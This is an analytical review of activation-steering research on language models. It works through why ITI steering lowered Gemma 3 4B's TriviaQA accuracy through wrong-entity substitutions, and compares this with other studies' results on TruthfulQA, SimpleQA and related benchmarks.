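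Nguyen published the result in *Week 4*, the report for 8 to 14 April. Steering lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 8.8 points and a p-value of 0.0002. Of the 43 answers that flipped from right to wrong, 30 were wrong-entity substitutions.

The number of flips in the other direction follows from these figures. A loss of 5.8% of 500 questions is a net loss of 29, so

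$$n_{01}=n_{10}-29=43-29=14.$$

Steering thus repaired 14 answers while it ruined 43:

| Change under steering | Questions | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, names another entity | 30 | 6.0% |
| Right to wrong, other | 13 | 2.6% |
| Wrong to right | 14 | 2.8% |
| Right both times or wrong both times | 443 | 88.6% |

These counts agree with the published statistics. Suppose that steering had no overall effect on accuracy, so that each of the 57 flips was equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 43 to 14 would be

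$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{14}\binom{57}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{57}\approx 0.0002,$$

which matches Nguyen's value. A standard approximation for paired answers also gives an interval of 2.9 to 8.7 points, almost the same as the published one.

Steering may have changed many more names than the 30 substitutions, because the last row of the table may include questions where Gemma gave a different wrong name each time. For example, if Gemma wrongly answered "John Carpenter" without steering and "James Cameron" with it, the question counts as wrong both times.

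### Was a right answer more at risk than a wrong one?

Comparing 43 with 14 can mislead, because the two counts come from groups of different sizes. A model that answers 450 of 500 questions correctly has 450 answers to lose and only 50 to repair. The harm and repair rates that Huang recommends correct for this. If $B$ is the number of questions that Gemma answered correctly without steering, they are

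$$\text{harm rate}=\frac{43}{B},\qquad \text{repair rate}=\frac{14}{500-B}.$$

The summaries don't report $B$, but the two rates are equal only if $B$ is about 377, or 75% of the questions. If $B$ is lower, a right answer was more likely to become wrong than a wrong answer was to become right.

Gemma's accuracy was probably lower than 75%. For the H-neuron study, Nguyen trained the classifier on 2,000 of the 3,500 questions, balanced between right and wrong answers. Gemma therefore got at least 1,000 of the 3,500 wrong, so its accuracy was at most 71%. If its accuracy was similar on the 500 test questions, the harm rate was at least 12% and the repair rate at most 10%. At an accuracy of 50%, the harm rate would be 17% and the repair rate 6%.

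A vector could produce this imbalance without specifically favoring falsehood. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a push unrelated to truth can easily move a model off the right answer but will seldom move it from a wrong answer to the right one. If the vector strengthened right answers in general, as its name suggests, we would expect it to correct more answers than it made wrong, or at least to make few wrong.

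Some of the flips may also have had nothing to do with steering. In the H-neuron study, Gemma's ten responses agreed on 89% of the questions and varied on the other 11%. Steering changed whether the answer was right on a similar share of the test questions, 11.4%, though this may be a coincidence. If the program sampled its answers at random instead of using greedy decoding, two runs without steering would also have produced flips. On average, those flips would go equally often in each direction, so they could inflate both the 43 and the 14 but couldn't explain the difference between them.

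It would be useful to know whether the flipped questions were the ones Gemma already answered inconsistently. If so, the steering vector mostly changed which of several similarly likely answers the model gave. If many came from the 89%, steering was changing answers that the model had given consistently.

### Which answers replaced the right ones?

In the project's overview, *A broader thesis, built from three anchors, inside one Gemma case study*, Nguyen describes the substitutions as swaps of one film, person or title for another from the same "semantic neighborhood", but gives no individual examples.

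The 30 substitutions make up 70% of the right-to-wrong flips, but with only 43 flips, the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 55% to 81%. Substitutions occurred on 6% of all 500 questions, with an interval of about 4% to 8%. This second figure is more informative for someone using the steered model, because on about one question in seventeen, the model would confidently give a wrong name where it would otherwise have given the right one.

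Nguyen doesn't break down the other 13 flips. According to the overview, the intervention "usually does not refuse", so the 13 may include some abstentions, as well as wrong dates or numbers and replies that never get to an answer. Even without these flips, accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points, because substitutions alone outnumbered repairs by 16.

The 55–81% interval accounts for the small number of flips but not for mistakes in classifying them. In *Week 4*, Nguyen rates the loss of accuracy among the project's most secure findings but notes that the failures were sorted by hand without a formal protocol. Some are hard to classify. If a question asks for a film and the model gives its director, the answer is closely related but has the wrong type. A reply that names the wrong actor and then says it isn't sure could count as a substitution or as hedging. Substitutions would still be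 a majority (22 of 43, or 51%) if a second reader moved as many as eight of them to another category. Having a second reader sort the replies without knowing which came from the steered model would make the figure more reliable.

The 70% should also be compared with the errors Gemma makes without steering. Near-miss entities are common among ordinary mistakes too, so steering may simply have produced more of the usual mistakes. Sorting the unsteered model's wrong answers the same way would show whether the proportions differ.

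### Does steering reweight the candidates blindly?

Nguyen's explanation is that the intervention "reweights candidate answers without knowing which candidate is correct". On this account, the added vector sometimes corrects an error by favoring the right name, but more often it puts a wrong name ahead of the right one.

This fits both the 14 repairs and how close the wrong answers were to the right ones. A vector that simply damaged the model's ability to answer would tend to produce broken text or unrelated names, and one that made it more cautious would produce refusals. Since the replacements were mostly closely related to the right answers, the model was probably still using the question to narrow the candidates.

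However, Nguyen inferred this explanation from the final answers. A direct test would record the probabilities of the right name and its replacement on each of the 30 questions, with and without steering. If Nguyen is right, the replacement should have had a noticeable probability without steering in most cases, and the two names' probabilities should have been closer than on questions where the right answer didn't change. The summaries report no such measurement.

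The push could also be consistently biased rather than blind. Models score well on TruthfulQA by avoiding popular answers, whereas on trivia questions the most familiar answer is often correct. If Gemma's steering vector came from TruthfulQA and partly discourages familiar answers, it would help on TruthfulQA and hurt on trivia. The replaced names would then tend to be better known than their replacements. A blind push would produce no such pattern, or perhaps the opposite one, since popular names are generally strong alternatives. The 30 pairs of answers would be enough for a first check.

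### Would a random push have done the same?

The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the loss, but it doesn't show that the truth direction was responsible, because any strong enough disturbance of the same heads might turn right answers into wrong ones. The usual check is to repeat the test with a random vector of the same size. If the random vector also made about 43 right answers wrong and about 14 wrong answers right, the content of the truth direction would hardly matter. If it changed only a few answers, the damage would come from something specific to the truth direction.

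The project has used such controls elsewhere. Scaling randomly chosen neurons had no effect on FaithEval, which supported the claim that the H-neurons were special. For SimpleQA, where ITI mostly made the model abstain, Nguyen reports that a control with random heads tied the failure to the chosen direction. The accounts of the TriviaQA test describe no equivalent, although the repository's guidelines call for negative controls for any new claim about an intervention. The SimpleQA control can't substitute for one on TriviaQA, because a direction may have a specific effect on hedging but affect names no differently than a random intervention would.

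In the original ITI study, steering LLaMA-7B in a random direction barely changed its main TruthfulQA score, which hints that random steering has a weaker effect. But the score can stay the same while many individual answers change, some for the better and some for the worse, and that experiment used a different model and different questions.

### How far the result extends

Steering raised the model's score on TruthfulQA but lowered it on TriviaQA, and either the answer format or the subject matter could account for the difference. The model chose answers to questions about misconceptions in the first test and wrote answers to trivia questions in the second. Running the 500 TriviaQA questions in both formats would separate the two effects. Li and colleagues saw a small gain on two-option TriviaQA, which suggests that the format matters, but the project's summaries don't include a similar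 test of Gemma.

The test also covers only one small model, one set of steering directions and one dataset, and *Detection Is Not Enough* presents the work as a case study of Gemma 3 4B. The effect on a larger model is hard to predict, because it would probably have more right answers that steering could turn wrong, but also a larger share of errors that steering could correct.

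## How do error categories separate a wrong entity from an abstention?

On TriviaQA, 30 of the 43 right answers that Gemma lost under steering became wrong names. On the harder SimpleQA questions, Nguyen found that ITI mostly made the same model stop committing to an answer. Accuracy can't distinguish these two failures, so a researcher has to label the replies to each question with and without steering and count the moves between categories.

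### Two interventions with the same accuracy

The table below gives invented counts for two interventions, A and B, tested on the same 100 questions. Each cell lists the count for A, then the count for B. "Wrong entity" means a wrong name of the right type, such as James Cameron for the director of *Alien*. "Wrong type" means a name of the wrong type, such as Ellen Ripley, the film's heroine. "Other" covers garbled or ambiguous replies.

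| Before steering | → Correct | → Wrong entity | → Wrong type | → Abstention | → Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (60) | 50 / 50 | 8 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| Wrong entity (30) | 4 / 4 | 25 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 18 | 0 / 0 |
| Wrong type (3) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Abstention (5) | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Other (2) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
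| Total after steering | 54 / 54 | 35 / 9 | 4 / 2 | 5 / 33 | 2 / 2 |

Interventions A and B each lower accuracy from 60% to 54%, turning ten right answers wrong and four wrong answers right. But nine of the ten new errors under A name another entity, while nine of the ten under B are abstentions. The total number of wrong names rises from 33 to 39 under A and falls to 11 under B.

SimpleQA's F-score, which also accounts for how many questions the model attempts, does separate the two. If "other" replies count as attempts, the score falls from 61.5 to 55.4 with A and rises to 64.7 with B. But the F-score depends only on the totals in the bottom row, so it can't show which answers the abstentions replaced. B's 28 new abstentions replaced 19 wrong answers and 9 right ones. The totals would be the same if they had replaced 9 wrong answers and 19 right ones, and B had repaired 14 wrong answers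 instead of 4.

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao et al., 2026) compares methods of training small models to answer factual questions. One method, KnowRL, encourages a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Qwen3-4B averaged 20.8% accuracy on five question sets after this training, compared with 28.6% without it. Longer training made the model refuse more often without improving its accuracy. KnowRL looks harmful by accuracy alone, but part of the loss may come from the refusals it is meant to encourage.

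*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared Pythia and Mamba, two models trained on the same text. Each answered 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly. But Pythia abstained or produced garbled text on 10 questions and Mamba on 2, so Mamba gave more false answers with the same accuracy.

### Labeling difficult replies

Some replies don't clearly belong in one category, so a grader needs rules before starting. The rules below are one workable set, applied to the *Alien* question.

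| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably Ridley Scott, but I'm not certain" | Correct, hedged | It offers one name, the right one |
| "Possibly James Cameron" | Wrong entity, hedged | It offers one name, a wrong one |
| "Several directors worked on the series, so I can't say" | Abstention | It offers no name |
| "Sir Ridley Scott" | Correct | It is another form of the same name |
| "Scott" | Correct | The question leaves only one likely Scott |
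| "Tony Scott" | Wrong entity | He is Ridley's brother, also a director |
| "Ridley Scott or James Cameron" | Other | It doesn't choose between them |
| "Ridley Scott. James Cameron directed the sequel." | Correct | The second name answers a different question |

A hedged reply counts as an answer rather than an abstention if it leaves the reader with a single name. Recording the hedge separately shows that a steered model has become more cautious, even if its answer hasn't changed. SimpleQA marks a reply that gives both the right name and a wrong one as incorrect, which is reasonable for measuring accuracy. But counting that reply as a wrong-entity substitution would be misleading, because it still includes the right name.

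The grader also needs the whole reply. Nguyen tested whether Gemma would comply with harmful requests and found that a 256-token limit had cut off some replies during their opening disclaimers, before the harmful part. Raising the limit to 5,000 tokens changed the conclusion. Similarly, a steered model might give several caveats before naming a director, and a short limit would make that answer look like an abstention.

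Aliases and partial names are harder to handle automatically. In *IRC-Bench*, Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin (2026) gave models passages based on oral histories, with the name of a person, place or event removed, and asked them to identify it. Their main score accepts the exact name or an alias listed in Wikidata, so "NYC" is correct for New York City. But only 51% of the entities had a listed alias, and the score counts correct answers in any other form as wrong.

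Aperstein and colleagues also report two looser scores. One accepts an answer if it contains the reference name or the reference name contains it. The other compares the sets of words $A$ and $B$ in the two names and accepts the answer if their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

is at least 0.5. Their best model that wrote its own answers scored 38.9% with exact matching, 41.4% with aliases, 47.9% with containment and 51.6% with the Jaccard rule. The choice of rule thus changes its accuracy by almost 13 points, more than twice the loss that steering caused in Gemma on TriviaQA.

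Looser rules can also hide substitutions. "Alien" is contained in "Aliens", so the containment rule would accept the sequel in place of the original film. "World War I" and "World War II" share two of their four distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is exactly 0.5 and they would count as the same answer.

A language model can grade by meaning instead of spelling, but its judgments need checking too. Aperstein and colleagues removed the names from their passages, then searched for any that remained. A string search for the listed names and aliases found 25 in about 25,000 passages, or 0.1%. GPT-4o checked a sample of 500 for the name or an obvious alias and flagged 6.8%. Without human ratings, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from aliases missing from the lists and how much from false alarms by GPT-4o.

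A grader that relies on association is especially likely to accept near-miss entities. To reward factual sentences during training, Fan and colleagues extract a subject and an object from each sentence and count how often the two appear close together in Wikipedia. In an audit of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. But the count doesn't measure how the two are related. Wikipedia often mentions James Cameron together with the *Alien* films, so "James Cameron directed *Alien*" would probably earn a reward. Fan and colleagues describe the counts as noisy and combine them with a separate check of the final answer. That check gives wrong, refused and empty answers the same penalty, so it doesn't distinguish substitution from abstention.

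People make mistakes as well, so it helps to have two of them label the replies without knowing which system produced each one. Sadi and colleagues did this for the 400 replies from Pythia and Mamba, and their two annotators agreed on 98.75%. That sounds nearly perfect, but almost all the replies were factual errors, so the annotators would have agreed on about 92% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

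$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.85, which is still high. The Gemma labels on TriviaQA have no comparable figure.

### What ITI did on SimpleQA

Nguyen reports that on SimpleQA, ITI replaced wrong answers with "meta-hedging", in which the model comments on its uncertainty instead of answering. In the transition table, this is a move from "wrong entity" or "wrong type" to "abstention". Nguyen doesn't give the counts needed to fill in the table or to work out how many right answers steering also replaced.

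Nguyen then checked whether any similar disturbance would have caused the failure, using what the project calls a "forced-commitment random-head control". The name suggests that the prompt required an answer and that Nguyen steered randomly chosen heads for comparison. If the model did have to answer, the control would test for more than hedging, because any harm to recall would appear as wrong answers. Nguyen concluded that the failure was specific to the direction and not a general effect of disturbing the model. Without the numbers, it is hard to judge how large the difference was.

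Nguyen also tried steering only the first three tokens of each reply, which reduced the hedging considerably and kept 90% of the gain on multiple-choice TruthfulQA but did not repair accuracy on SimpleQA. Directions learned from an updated version of TruthfulQA made Gemma attempt more questions without getting more of them right, so on balance they must have replaced abstentions with wrong answers.

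The three-token result suggests that much of the hedging came from steering later in the reply. Substitutions may persist, though, because the vector could change the name at the first answer token. If that token is among the first three, stopping the steering afterward wouldn't bring the right name back. Running the restricted version on the TriviaQA questions would test this, but Nguyen doesn't report doing so.

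One possible source of the hedging is the data behind the directions. Since TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as true, someone who builds a truth direction has to decide whether such replies belong among the true examples. *A mini-project for the Neel Nanda MATS track*, a small experiment with ITI, made this choice adjustable. It included "I don't know" replies in the mean of the positive examples with a weight $\beta$, so that

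$$\mu_+=\frac{\sum_{i\in T}x_i+\beta\sum_{j\in D}x_j}{|T|+\beta|D|},$$

where $T$ is the set of true answers, $D$ the set of "I don't know" replies and $x$ an activation. A larger $\beta$ made the direction more cautious, but the model then gave fewer useful answers. Other internal features can have a similar effect, such as one that is active on unfamiliar names and makes a model decline more often when a researcher strengthens it.

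### Why the two tests may have come out differently

The results on TriviaQA and SimpleQA mostly concern different rows of the transition table, so they conflict less than they appear to. The TriviaQA result covers answers that were right before steering, while the SimpleQA result mainly covers answers that were already wrong.

The difficulty of the questions makes this difference large. In Fan and colleagues' tests of unmodified models close to Gemma's size, Qwen3-4B answered 52.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 3.0% of SimpleQA questions, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.8% and 2.2%. If Gemma also got about 3% of SimpleQA right, a sample of 500 questions would contain only about 15 right answers, and steering could cause no more wrong-entity substitutions than that. On 500 TriviaQA questions, Gemma would probably start with 250 or more right answers.

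A single vector could therefore have both effects, making the model hedge on questions it would otherwise get wrong and change the name on questions it would otherwise get right. Hedging may have been common on TriviaQA. Any wrong answer that became "I don't know" would be among the 443 questions without a flip. Nguyen's statement that the intervention usually did not cause refusals comes from a discussion of the right-to-wrong flips, so it may not apply to those 443 questions. Labeling all 500 pairs of replies would show how often the model hedged, without any new runs.

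The prompts may also have contributed. A model told to reply with a name has less room to hedge than one that may explain itself. Aperstein and colleagues told models to give only the entity's name, and at most 2.5% of the errors they sampled were empty or meaningless. In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues instead asked three chat models to answer "directly and completely". Of 128 replies that initially seemed to contain a wrong fact with further claims built on it, 17 actually hedged or refused. These studies used different models and questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Nguyen's accounts of the two Gemma tests don't include the prompts. Running both question sets with both prompts would be the simplest way to separate the explanations.

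Nguyen's project had a related scoring problem on FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows a supplied passage. At high steering strengths, Gemma began writing its answers in words instead of giving the letter of an option. The scoring program looked for letters, so it counted these replies as resisting the passage. Nguyen then matched the text to the options and found that the model was following the passage more often. An automatic count of abstentions could also be wrong if a change in format is scored as a change in behavior.

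### Same type or close in meaning?

A wrong name can be of the right type without being close to the right answer. Aperstein and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini sort 200 errors from each of six setups (three models, each with two kinds of prompt). The table shows the results for the prompts with worked examples.

| Kind of error, % | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right type, unrelated | 42.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
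| Right type, related | 25.5 | 24.0 | 17.0 |
| Wrong type | 27.5 | 22.5 | 35.0 |
| Partial match | 4.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Empty or meaningless | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

Across all six setups, unrelated names of the right type made up 42 to 52% of errors, and related names made up 13.5 to 25.5%. For example, naming Okinawa instead of Iwo Jima was a related error, since both were island battles of the Pacific War. Naming the boxer Jack Johnson instead of Lou Ambers, another boxer, was an unrelated error.

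Someone could reasonably disagree about the boxers, because they share a profession, which is more specific than both being people, and a trivia question could ask for a boxer. How many errors count as close therefore depends on how narrowly the grader defines a type. This may partly explain why *FactNet* found confusion of related entities to be the most common kind of error, while Aperstein and colleagues found it less common than unrelated errors.

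The proportions probably don't carry over to Gemma. Many passages lacked enough clues to identify the entity, and GPT-4o rated about half of them unlikely or impossible to solve. A model guessing from weak clues will often name something unrelated, but a wrong-entity substitution replaces a correct answer, so the new name is more likely to be closely related.

The Gemma labels don't make this distinction. *Detection Is Not Enough* describes the failure as picking "the wrong nearby fact", but gives only a single count of 30 substitutions. It doesn't report how many of the new names had the right type, or how many of those were also close to the right answer. If the *IRC-Bench* proportions did apply, between a fifth and two-fifths of the right-type names would be related, or about 6 to 11 of the 30.

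In a second labeling pass, the grader could check whether the new name has the type the question asks for, and whether it shares anything more specific with the right answer, such as a film series, a period or a collaborator. The grader could also count how often the two names appear together in Wikipedia, much as Fan and colleagues do for subjects and objects. The count would be a rough measure of closeness, but it wouldn't depend on anyone's judgment of which names are close.

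### What each failure costs a reader

Whether an intervention is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention or "other" reply 0, and a wrong name costs $c$ points. In the invented example, the totals are

$$60-33c\ \text{(unsteered)},\qquad 54-39c\ \text{(A)},\qquad 54-11c\ \text{(B)}.$$

A is worse than no steering for any positive penalty $c$, because it gives fewer right answers and more wrong ones. B is better than no steering once $c$ exceeds $6/22$, or about 0.27. For someone checking medical or legal facts, the penalty for a wrong name is surely higher than that. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong guesses, B is as bad as A, and both are worse than no steering.

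A wrong name can also lead to further false statements, whereas a plain "I don't know" makes no claims. Sadi and colleagues tested this with the three chat models, using 111 SimpleQA replies in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In the 106 cases where the model did continue, the share of replies with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of false or unsupported later claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75. None of the 111 original replies corrected itself. A reader of such a reply gets the wrong name along with one or two further false details that make it look better supported.

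Sadi and colleagues selected replies that built on the first error, so the 92.5% is not the rate for wrong answers in general. A short reply with only a name would have no later claims to get wrong. Replacing the first error with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as replacing it with the right fact, so the correction did not work simply by supplying the truth. On the 97 items where the models continued after both kinds of replacement, 45% of replies had a later error after the right fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

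The models could seldom answer these questions correctly, getting only 2 of 111 right when asked each one again on its own. In a wrong-entity substitution, by contrast, the unsteered model gives the right answer. After naming James Cameron, a steered model might describe *Alien* accurately, invent details to fit Cameron or correct its error. Sadi and colleagues propose repeating their experiment on questions that each model can answer correctly, and the 30 Gemma substitutions would suit a small first test.

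## Do other models and steering methods fail in the same way?

The 30 wrong-entity substitutions come from one small model, Gemma, and one steering method. In tests of other models and methods, steering often failed to correct errors, but it also raised scores on TruthfulQA, sometimes by a lot. Whether these results are relevant to substitution depends on whether the model wrote its own answers and what the researchers recorded about the wrong ones.

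### Seven models and no corrected answers

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) ran the test most similar to the one on Gemma. They steered seven open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 TriviaQA questions. The models wrote their own answers, and a program compared them with the reference answers, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. Without steering, accuracy ranged from 9% to 61%.

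Roy and colleagues steered seven models along the difference between each model's mean activations on right and wrong answers. They applied this steering at the layer where a probe best separated right answers from wrong ones, at strengths of plus and minus one, two and three standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

The seven models made about 2,550 errors in total. Steering them at several strengths produced about 15,000 replies, none of which contained a correction. Steering Gemma probably corrected 6 to 10% of its errors. At that rate, steering Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate of the seven, would have corrected about 12 to 20 of its 195 errors at each strength.

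However, the intervention was much narrower than ITI, which shifts dozens of heads at every generated token. Roy and colleagues changed one layer at one position, the last token of the prompt. That position is sensible because the model's first answer token is predicted there, but the change may have been too weak to alter the prediction. The paper is also inconsistent about how many layers it tested. One passage mentions a second layer, also with no corrections, while the limitations section describes a test of only one.

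An exact zero is suspicious because Roy and colleagues also got it when the models sampled their answers at random, and sampling alone should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one. If they used the same random seed with and without steering, an intervention that never took effect would produce exactly this result. They don't report how many replies changed at all, which would show whether the intervention took effect.

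The study also doesn't report how many right answers steering made wrong, or what any of the wrong answers became. It counts only corrections, so its results can neither confirm nor contradict the Gemma substitutions.

Its other main result is that a simple measure of the model's confidence, based on the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, detected errors better than the probes did in the five larger models. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper reports two different figures for Pythia-6.9B. The abstract gives a difference of 0.157 and the results table gives 0.101, for scores where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence measure is better by both figures, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the steering result.

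### Written answers that got worse

In two other studies, steering increased the number or severity of false statements. The first builds on *Do I Know This Entity?*, which examined models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits activations into many rarely active features called latents. Some latents indicated whether a model recognized an athlete or a film. Steering with them could make the model refuse to answer questions about entities it recognized, or invent facts about ones it didn't.

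In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino found a similar latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason, and tried to use it to make the model refuse at the right times. Steering with that latent alone had no effect on how well the model did this. Switching off 200 latents (0.3% of the total) had a strong effect, 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of switching off 200 random ones.

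Vicentino had Claude grade the answers and found that, on questions about known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and right answers had fallen from 8% to zero. Before the grading, the result had looked like a success.

If these rates cover the same questions, the share of replies that were neither right nor wrong fell from 30% to 23%. At most 8 points of the 15-point rise in wrong answers can therefore have come from right answers, and at least 7 must have come from replies that were previously neither, such as refusals. Vicentino doesn't report what the new wrong answers were. Some may have named another entity, but others may have given, for example, the wrong birth date for a known athlete.

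The 8% starting point is low for entities the model supposedly knows, and it left few right answers to lose. Even so, this test includes a comparison with random latents, which the Gemma test on TriviaQA lacks. The comparison links the damage to the chosen latents and illustrates that an intervention can have a highly specific effect and still be harmful.

Raj found that a hallucination vector made written answers slightly worse whether it was added or subtracted. The vector came from pairs of answers, one that invents something or accepts a false premise and one that sticks to the facts. Adding it should make a model hallucinate more, and subtracting it should make the model hallucinate less. On 150 TruthfulQA questions with two supplied answers, the probabilities moved as intended in seven of eight cases (four models, each steered in both directions), by 3.5 to 9.2 percentage points.

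Raj then had the same four models write answers to 24 prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer for hallucination from 0 to 4, with no indication of whether it came from a steered model. The average score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering, whether the models were steered toward hallucination or away from it.

One possible explanation is that steering damaged the models generally. Across all the behaviors Raj steered, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by an average of 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B also failed to finish 5 of its 24 replies when Raj steered it toward hallucination, and Raj left those prompts out of the comparison for that model.

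The 0.22-point rise is small, though, and Raj didn't check the grader against human ratings. The score measures how much a model makes up but doesn't record what it makes up. For example, one prompt asks which Western countries have shorter paid vacations than the United States, falsely assuming that some do. A model can score badly by naming countries, but this isn't wrong-entity substitution because there is no correct country to replace.

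### Errors that don't involve names

Steering has also had limited success on tasks with no entity to recall. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 descriptions of patients or messages from patients, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A program searched the models' free-text replies for words that signaled urgency. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, but a probe on its activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, with a score of 0.982.

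Basu and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between hazards the model had detected and hazards it had missed. At low strength, it corrected 5 of the 79 misses and turned 5 of the 65 detections into misses, about the same as a random vector (7 and 7). At ten times that strength, it corrected 19 misses and lost 4 detections. Steering with SAE latents changed no outcomes. In a second model with built-in medical concepts, steering corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 detections, no better than changing random concepts.

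The net gain of 15 at high strength is the opposite of what happened with Gemma on TriviaQA. This is probably because every hazard calls for the same kind of answer, so a single vector can push the model toward the right answer on all of them, while the 500 trivia questions have different answers. These counts also cover only the hazards, and a model that raises the alarm more often will detect more of them even if its judgment hasn't improved.

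Some of the 19 corrections may also be changes in wording. The program often missed advice in the third person, such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A better version of the program raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73% without any steering, which suggests that about half of the 79 misses were scoring errors.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler setting in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target number, writing out each step and backtracking when it got stuck. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the answer would be right with a score of about 0.94, but steering attention heads changed very few outcomes. At best, steering corrected 5 of 256 puzzles and made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong. In another setting, it corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Even a vector optimized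 to make right answers more likely gave no consistent improvement.

Unlike Roy and colleagues, both studies recorded corrections and losses separately. But the errors they examined were missed hazards and failed calculations, not near-miss entities, so they only bear on whether steering can correct errors in general.

### Gains on written TruthfulQA answers

The best evidence in favor of steering comes from models that wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, argue that ITI often steers the wrong attention heads. Their method trains a small network on each head's activations to find the heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then adds the same kind of vector as ITI, with more weight on the better heads. GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative:

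| Model | Measure, % | Unsteered | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | True | 33.3 | 54.6 | 77.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Informative | 5.3 | 6.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | True | 76.1 | 57.5 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Informative | 22.7 | 25.8 | 39.8 |

The improvement on Llama 2 is large, and refusals alone can't explain it, because the share of informative answers rose too. On Qwen, which was already fairly truthful, the share of true answers rose by only 4.5 points. The informativeness scores are low because the judge had to mark even a correct answer such as "No, that's false" as uninformative. Part of the gain may therefore come from longer explanations.

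ITI lowered Qwen's truthfulness score by 18.6 points. The judge counted a plain refusal as true, so refusals can't explain the drop. Steering must have replaced replies that were true, or that made no claim, with false statements. This is the closest parallel to the Gemma result in the pro-steering literature, but Zhan and colleagues don't break down the false statements by type.

One proposed explanation is that ITI fails on Qwen and Llama 3.1 because heads in these models share some of their components, but other results cast doubt on this. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) found that ITI raised the joint score for truth and informativeness from 43.0% to 53.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36.9% to 47.3% on Mistral 7B, whose heads also share components. It made almost no difference on Qwen2.5 7B. The study that proposed the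 explanation used different versions of some models, so the settings or the models' training may matter more than the shared components.

Dalili and colleagues compared eight steering methods on four models, again with written answers. The joint score rose in 28 of the 32 combinations. Their own method, COBRAS, treats activations as points on a sphere and rotates them toward examples of true answers, in a direction that depends on the current activation. It had the highest average score on every model, including 68.1% on Llama 3.1 8B. On that model, COBRAS raised truthfulness from 45.1% to 82.8% but lowered informativeness from 97.6% to 84.9%. The original ITI study found a weaker version of this trade-off.

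Recent work often uses the same kind of evaluation. *IDEEA* (2026), which adapts the steering vector to each input, scores written TruthfulQA answers for truth and informativeness. *TRACESTEER* (2026) also scores answers this way. It steers diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token.

These scores show that steering can make a model repeat fewer misconceptions in its own words. They are weak evidence about substitution because they are totals and most TruthfulQA questions don't ask for one particular name.

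### Do the gains carry over to factual recall?

Several papers report that directions learned on TruthfulQA also help with trivia. This may not contradict the Gemma result, because in most of these papers the model ranked supplied answers rather than writing its own. The original ITI study did this, and *Steering When Necessary* (2025) followed its procedure with Llama 2 7B Chat. In the 2025 paper, ITI raised the share of probability on correct answers from 61.2% to 66.5% on TriviaQA, and from 49.5% to 56.5% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The paper's own method, which steers only when needed, did better still. It concludes that the vectors capture "general real-world truth features".

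That conclusion goes too far for written answers, where the right name can still lose to one that the tester didn't supply.

Dalili and colleagues also had models rank answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. COBRAS kept accuracy close to that of the best method, but some other methods clearly lost accuracy, especially on Natural Questions. Steering can therefore damage factual knowledge even when the right answer is among the options. COBRAS steers less on prompts unlike its training examples, which may partly explain why it preserved accuracy.

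Zhan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that steering can improve written answers on benchmarks other than TruthfulQA. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat using attention heads selected on TruthfulQA and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. On MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 21.0% to 30.4% with ITI and 36.4% with REAL. On CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a short story are related, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 47.0% with ITI and 51.3% with REAL.

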